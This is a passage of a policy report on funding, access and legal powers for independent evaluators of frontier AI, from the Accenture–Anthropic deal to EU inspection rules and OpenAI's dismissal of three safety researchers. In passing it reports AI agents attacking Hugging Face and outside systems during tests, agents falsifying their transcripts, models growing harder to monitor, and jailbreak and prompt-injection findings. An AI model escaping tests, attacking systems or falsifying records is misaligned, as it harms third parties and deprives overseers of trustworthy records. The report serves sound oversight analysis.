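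Friendships can also affect an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside. US law also requires an accounting firm to give up an audit client if the client hires a member of the audit team into certain senior jobs within a year, but no such law covers AI evaluators. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company would rule out many of the people able to do the work, so a more practical rule would keep individuals from evaluating the companies where their own ties are closest.

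### Who can stop paying

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who could cut off its money and what might prompt them to do so.

| Source of support | Who can withdraw it | Pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company assessed | That company | Keep the client, by being lenient or accepting a narrow scope |
| Free model use and computing | The company that donates it | Avoid a quarrel that would also interrupt other research |
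| Philanthropy | Each donor | Follow the donors' interests, which may include shares in AI companies |
| Pooled industry fund | Each company its own share, or all of them together | Avoid findings that embarrass the whole industry |
| Government grants and contracts | The agency, or the politicians who set its budget | Fit official priorities, which can change after an election |

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR has never taken money from an AI company, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Each donor also has less influence because there are many of them.

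But some of those donors have financial links to the companies. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

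Two of METR's listed supporters have a more direct link to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn provides most of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt cofounded Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. As stated on its website, METR's ban on gifts covers employees of AI companies but not investors in them. There is no public evidence that any donor has influenced an assessment, but these links are relevant to readers of METR's reports on Anthropic.

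Free use of AI companies' models is the closest METR comes to taking their money. Gyges objects that tokens, the units in which companies sell model use, are the companies' main product and as good as cash. But an evaluator has to run the model it is testing, and if it paid to do so, its donors would in effect be funding the AI company. METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, though, so a company that cut them off would interrupt much more than METR's assessment of that company. This gives the company some leverage over METR.

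Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and small to support evaluation at the scale required. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. If four companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could withdraw a quarter of the fund but couldn't cut off only the evaluator that wrote the report. Somebody would still have to choose the evaluators, and if the companies' industry body did this, evaluators might have to please all the companies instead of just one.

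### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, the company named Accenture as the first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion "in building capacity in this area" over five years.

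Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, adds the two figures together in its headline. The announcement says only that the companies expect to invest, which is weaker than a promise, and "capacity in this area" could cover training consultants or building tools as well as assessing Claude. Unless the companies publish what they counted, nobody outside them could say in 2031 whether they had invested as expected.

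Even so, $200 million a year from each side would be a huge sum for this field. At AVERI's planned cost per employee, it would pay for about 430 people, more than Olson's count of full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined. There aren't that many experienced evaluators looking for work. Using the money to train new ones would increase the supply, but if Accenture spends it on hiring from METR and SecureBio, the main effect will be higher salaries for evaluators, and some will move from nonprofits to a firm that Anthropic pays.

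Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither was available yet. Governments already fund some evaluators, including METR, but no scheme pays for regular assessments of every frontier company. Anthropic could still have made the funding more independent on its own, for example by putting several years of fees into a fund run by an outside trustee, so that it could not stop paying an evaluator that criticised it.

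Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem for its independence than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. According to TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program*, tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also to get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the tool's largest deployment. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude often deceived its users, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues sell and install.

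US rules for auditors of listed companies would probably forbid this combination. An auditor may buy a client's products in the ordinary course of business but may not have a direct business relationship with the client, such as a joint venture. The standard Anthropic published in October is less precise. It rules out equity and financial or operational dependence. Accenture looks financially independent, because its revenue is almost $70 billion a year and even $200 million from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of that. Its operational independence is less clear, because tens of thousands of its programmers use Claude. The people who run its Claude business would also have far more to lose than the 0.3% suggests.

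Accenture can find staff on a scale that METR can't, and Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Its clients would also blame it if Claude damaged their systems, which gives it some reason to look for faults. These are reasons to use Accenture alongside evaluators that have no stake in selling Claude, but not to treat its approval as equivalent to theirs.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

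*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that bears on who should pay evaluators. Most arguments on that question rely on analogy or common sense.

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The formal safeguards looked strong. Audit teams had to be technically qualified and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

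In practice, the system was corrupt. Auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Among plants that stayed in the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as legal when independent measurements showed it was not. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

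Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks;
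- in the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The back-checks made sustained cheating risky. An auditor who falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a check, would have an 89% chance of facing at least one:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal (about 6%, down from 29%). They also reported readings 50–70% higher than auditors in the old system did. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest people.

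The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate benefit in the second year, but that evidence didn't come from the randomised comparison. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

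### What would work for AI companies

Gujarat had qualification rules, a limit on how long a firm could keep a client and penalties for false reports, which resemble some common proposals for AI evaluation. These safeguards did little while the plant chose and paid the auditor. Some auditors who worked under both systems were honest when the system rewarded honesty, which weakens the common defence that company-paid evaluators have integrity. AI evaluators publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to falsify 29% of their results. Pressure is more likely to affect what they agree to examine and how they word their conclusions.

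Back-checks would suit some AI tests well. If a company kept the exact checkpoint that an evaluator had tested, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the capability tests, which would be much cheaper than sending chemists to a factory. Back-checks would be harder to use for alignment. The amount of a pollutant in wastewater has a true value, so two competent teams measuring it in the same week should roughly agree, but teams just as competent could honestly reach different conclusions when looking for scheming in the same transcripts. If their pay depended on agreeing, both would have a reason to give the most conventional answer, which is a bad incentive in a field that needs people to notice new problems.

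Random assignment would also be difficult. It works when many firms can do the same job, but SecureBio and Transluce are not interchangeable, and the few evaluators able to assess training runs have limited staff. A central body, rather than the company, could still choose among the suitable evaluators.

Central payment would solve less for AI than it did in Gujarat, because AI evaluators also depend on companies for access. A Gujarat plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity or have to close, whereas an AI company can usually stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes. Duflo and colleagues think plants cut pollution because a regulator would see the more accurate reports, and this regulator did impose penalties. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund might well produce franker reports, but whether companies then changed their behaviour would depend on who read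 the reports and what those readers could do in response.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own rules

No regulator sets the terms for outside evaluation, so evaluators have written some themselves, including the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. SecureBio, a forum member that helped write the standard, has explained how it applies each part.

SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the planned release version, and for one without filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something relevant, it must say so in its public report. These disclosures make a company's refusal visible but don't give SecureBio a right to access.

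SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it discloses whether it took money and never accepts funding that depends on the results. No AI developer may control its research or assessments, financially or organisationally. These conflict-of-interest rules prevent the most direct pressure, but a company can still pay in full for a critical report and then never hire the evaluator again. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

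SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see the reports in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, whether for commercial reasons or because it could help someone cause biological harm, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Reports must also give the tools and settings used and how long the evaluators had access to the model.

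SecureBio has added rules that protect the tests themselves. It keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on the private and shared tasks, because a model that does much better on the shared ones might have seen them in training. It also gives companies only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, which makes it harder for the company to quote only the flattering parts.

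METR refuses fees that AEF-1 would permit. It commits to reducing other conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Disclosure suits ties that an evaluator can't easily end, such as staff friendships, but few readers know enough about the people involved to judge how much to discount the findings.

AEF-1 gives readers information about the conditions of an assessment but much less about the assessors' competence. At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which evaluators to trust, and on which subjects. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) also reports a complaint by the researcher Deb Raji that auditors had no protection against retaliation. Evaluators can't protect themselves by writing their own standard, because it doesn't bind the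 companies that might retaliate.

The standard also can't make up for narrow terms that an evaluator has already accepted. Transluce will document its unpaid pilot at OpenAI under AEF-1, but it has agreed to publish nothing about internal models, so a rule against redacting unfavourable findings won't help readers learn about those models.

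## What governments can require to be checked

A law can require a company to let evaluators in, but the evaluators' own standards can't. Three government powers matter here. The first is to make a company publish information or hand it over. The second is to inspect, by testing a model or examining the systems around it. The third is to stop a model, by blocking its release or ordering the company to withdraw it. A government with only the first power has to rely on the company's account of what its tests found. The table shows who had each power in December 2026.

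| | Demand disclosure | Inspect or test | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, including internal documents | Yes, up to the access employees have | Yes, on the EU market |
| California | Yes | No | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| US federal government | By agreement | By agreement | Not by statute, though the administration has an approval process in practice |
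| United Kingdom | By agreement | By agreement | No |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this.

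The Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, summarises what signatories promise to do. They write a safety framework and give the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. Before releasing a model, they send the Office a report on its risks, safeguards and external evaluations. The public may see only summaries.

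Under the Code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model before release, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company looked for evaluators early and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work. After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards. It can't take legal action against people who test in good faith, and it can delay their publications by more than 30 business days only if the risk is unusually serious. These rules provide some of the protection from retaliation that outside auditors have asked for. The company still chooses its evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, but it must publish its selection criteria.

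Signatories must also decide who inside the company oversees systemic risk, who is responsible for managing it, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the arrangement works. These roles resemble the layers in the voluntary White House Accord. The main difference is that a regulator can ask a signatory for evidence that the people in these roles do their jobs.

### How far the Commission can look

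The AI Office usually has to question the company first. It can evaluate a model to check compliance if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

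"Other technical means" could have kept lawyers busy for years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, settles most of the question. The final rules keep the broad access in the March draft. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
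- every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

The Commission could ask for whatever access the best-placed employee has, which is more than any embedded evaluator has obtained, including METR at Anthropic. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so a company could argue that a particular request goes too far. The rules also have no provision for interviewing staff, though interviews are often how evaluators learn what to ask for.

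The Commission can require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could study the tests and train its model to pass them. But the same logs might reveal that a model had broken out of a test. The UK AI Security Institute monitored its own network traffic and so caught Mythos 5 attacking real systems. The Commission's experts would need similar monitoring.

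Finding independent experts may be harder than getting access. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all work with OpenAI under agreements. The rules don't exclude them automatically, but these ties would count against the organisations with the most relevant experience.

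In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) proposed, as a compromise, that people be allowed to move straight from AI companies into evaluation work until August 2028, with stricter limits on past ties after that. Evaluators would also have to wait a year before taking a job with a provider. The final rules include neither the transition period nor the waiting period, but they do require experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not. Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluation findings. The final text does not require this and protects business secrets at length, so the public could still learn very little from a thorough inspection.

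Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request safety measures if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million.

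### The first test of these powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 24 August. The Commission asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to test and secure those models.

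By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient.

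In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The replies arrived on 24 November. Regnier refused to say how many incidents they listed, according to Huang (2026), in *Bloomberg: AI Tests Hacked Outsiders, EU Plans Formal Probes of Two Firms*, a Taiwanese news report.

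So far the Commission has used only its power to request information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, considers the exemption clear. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

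The exemption looks weaker for some of the models than for others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to call Sol's behaviour pre-market research. Even a complete victory for the Commission might change little for the research model, because the Commission can't recall a model that was never on sale, and its power to restrict models on the EU market doesn't let it halt a training run in California.

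The other constraint is staff. Huang reports that the AI Office gained a 38-person enforcement team at the end of July, less than a fifth the size of OpenAI's safety staff. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing use and evaluation results. The Commission now has most of the legal access needed for these checks, but 38 people could not use it on every important model.

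### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies almost entirely on disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

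Neither document requires an outside audit. The report has to state how much outside evaluators were involved, and a company that used none could comply by saying so. The law lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no power to test whether they are right.

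Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but some of the agents involved falsified their transcripts, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether the company had to report it.

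The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But someone first has to discover that a statement is false. Since the state can't run its own tests, that may well depend on an employee coming forward.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it doesn't require an outside audit, but companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office for frontier AI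 within its Department of Financial Services. The office could matter more than the penalties, because permanent staff who read every company's filings may notice when a company's filings stop making sense.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

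| | Evaluators | Approval | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | An evaluation programme under the new regulator | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | An evaluation programme under the new regulator | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A licensing system, with the power to refuse |
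| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could block a model and limit how fast capabilities grow | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; most measures would start after 18 months |

A government that can only block a model must find evidence that the model is dangerous, perhaps within days of learning that it exists. If the developer needs approval instead, the developer must produce evidence that the model is safe, and delay hurts the developer rather than the public. But a short-staffed regulator could then hold up harmless models for months, or approve dangerous ones because it had no time to examine them properly.

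Approval at release would also come too late to prevent incidents during testing, like those of 2026. The SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, because evaluators working inside a company could examine internal models. Its 18-month delay is a weakness because METR expects its own conclusions about AI agents to go out of date within months.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the federal government already has an informal power to stop a release. That power may work while companies want to stay on good terms with the White House, but without a statute, models have no public standard to meet, and a later administration could drop the practice. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

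None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have set state AI laws aside for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the bills may have a better chance when their sponsors reintroduce them, though Trump could still veto them.

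### Public institutes that test by agreement

The UK and US governments began testing frontier models before the EU had the power to, and they do it with the companies' permission. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, several times as many as METR. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no law requires them to hand over a model. In April 2024, months after leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the institute that access.

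The institute's access has improved a great deal since then. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined, but it also found that some safeguards had improved. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A company can read such a result as praise or criticism, which probably makes it easier for the company to keep granting access.

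The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does similar work in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but doesn't regulate. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Problems can get fixed quickly when companies cooperate with government testers. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An adversarial regulator might have taken months to get the same access.

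But CAISI's harshest published results, from September 2025, are about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download their weights. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The government had asked CAISI to examine Chinese models, so politics may explain the choice as well as access does. The public now knows more about how DeepSeek's models fail than about most of what CAISI has found in unreleased American models.

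Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network's 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, aims to help new outside evaluators run existing tests that a program or another model scores. Evaluators should first define what they want to measure, try hard to bring out a model's full ability, record every change to the test, and compare the automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. If more organisations ran these tests well, METR and the public institutes could spend less time on routine testing.

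The guidance deliberately covers the easiest part of the work. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Alignment claims usually depend on the last two. A new evaluator could follow every step and find that a model scored 40% on a hacking test, but have no official advice on whether 40% is dangerous or whether the score reflects the model's full ability.

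## What employees can reveal, and what happens when they do

If a model scores 40% on an evaluator's hacking test, the employee who ran the company's own version may know that the model scored 60% with better tools, that a colleague disputed the result, or that the team gave up on a harder test halfway through. The finished report may mention none of this. Safety staff also know which records exist, and they often fetch them for evaluators.

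Without such a contact, outsiders can struggle to establish basic facts. On 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face attack, citing a New York Times report that the company had given outside investigators only one week of data. The investigators' agreement covered 18 days. Both figures could be right if most of the records came from one week, but only someone who had handled the records could confirm that. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR in that investigation, and the company fired him about five weeks after the investigators published their report.

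### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The Journal did not name them at first. It later cited anonymous sources identifying them as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three deny having told the press about their dismissal.

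All three worked close to the evidence that outsiders most want to see. Korbak studied monitorability, or how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and investigated why it had dropped in models of Astra's class. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme.

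On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They gave further details on social media, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (The News International, 2026). Everything in this table is the researchers' own account.

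| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which he says OpenAI told him verbally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, with the knowledge of board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
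| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

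Two weeks later the Journal added details, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs.

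In their letter, Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of an article in The Information about Astra's design. They pointed out that the article had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three, that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work, or that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled, who received it, which rule it thinks they broke or when that rule came into force. It may have good reasons, since describing a leak can reveal the same information again. But without those facts, nobody outside the company can check its denial that the firings were retaliation.

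The researchers' account is more specific, and Wang's includes an admission, but the researchers' letter doesn't mention Signal. Disappearing messages are a normal precaution among people who worry about hackers, but they delete the record that could have shown whether the chats contained secrets, which makes it harder for the researchers to clear themselves.

Both accounts could be mostly true. The researchers say OpenAI was making up its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak could have done what the job required and still broken a rule as OpenAI later interpreted it. If so, the next employee who acts as METR's contact will face the same risk.

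### Secrets that evaluators need

OpenAI does have secrets to protect, and a company could hardly keep its secrets if it let each researcher decide what to share. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

The facts an evaluator needs most are often the ones a competitor would pay for. METR could judge whether people reading an agent's reasoning would catch it misbehaving only because companies had told METR how their models were designed. If a rule let staff share "safety information" but not "model designs", those design details would fall into both categories.

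Fear can do more damage than the rules themselves. Suppose that eight employees know that a team dropped an alarming test, and each independently has a 25% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears of it is

1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 90%.

If a dismissal scares the eight employees and each one's chance of speaking up drops to 5%, the chance that at least one of them speaks up falls to about 34%. It may fall further, because all eight have heard about the same dismissal and may all decide to keep quiet.

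It is hard to say how much fear there is at OpenAI. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the writers had already left the company and had an interest in saying so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI two years earlier, so the problem may be older than the dismissals.

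### Making it safer to talk

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The simplest way is to give staff a dated list of what they may share with each evaluator. An employee could check the list before sending a message, and a company that dismissed someone for sharing too much would have to show what they had shared that the list did not allow.

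Any list of what staff may share will leave things out, especially in an investigation, so the rule for unlisted information matters a great deal. If staff need permission to share it, the evaluator will hear mostly what the company expected to tell it. The company could instead let staff share unlisted information unless a named manager objects within, say, a day. The company would keep a veto, but its objections would be on the record, so the evaluator could report how often it objected.

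A company could also set up an approved, encrypted channel between staff and the evaluator. The evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement, so a message sent this way would not be a public leak, and staff would not need to use Signal. An outside custodian could store the messages and release them only if the company had real evidence of wrongdoing. These records might have settled much of the argument about the three researchers.

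Encryption does little to protect an employee if the information itself reveals who shared it. If only four people knew about a dropped test and the evaluator asks about it the next morning, their manager can narrow the source to those four. The evaluator would need to wait before asking, or ask about many tests at once.

Direct access to a board committee suits the most serious concerns, because a committee may be able to delay a release and an evaluator usually can't. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's committee only after they had lost their jobs. Employees would be better protected if the company needed the committee's consent to dismiss anyone who had brought it a concern. Banks often protect the head of internal audit similarly by requiring the board or its audit committee to approve that person's removal. An employee who expected to be fired for good reason could abuse such a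 rule by filing a complaint first, so the committee would have to decide quickly.

The channel to evaluators would probably improve outside checking the most. A dropped test or a disputed score rarely seems serious enough to take to a board, but it may be exactly the information an evaluator lacks.

### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers asked departing employees never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Vox later revealed the terms. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released most former employees from the promise.

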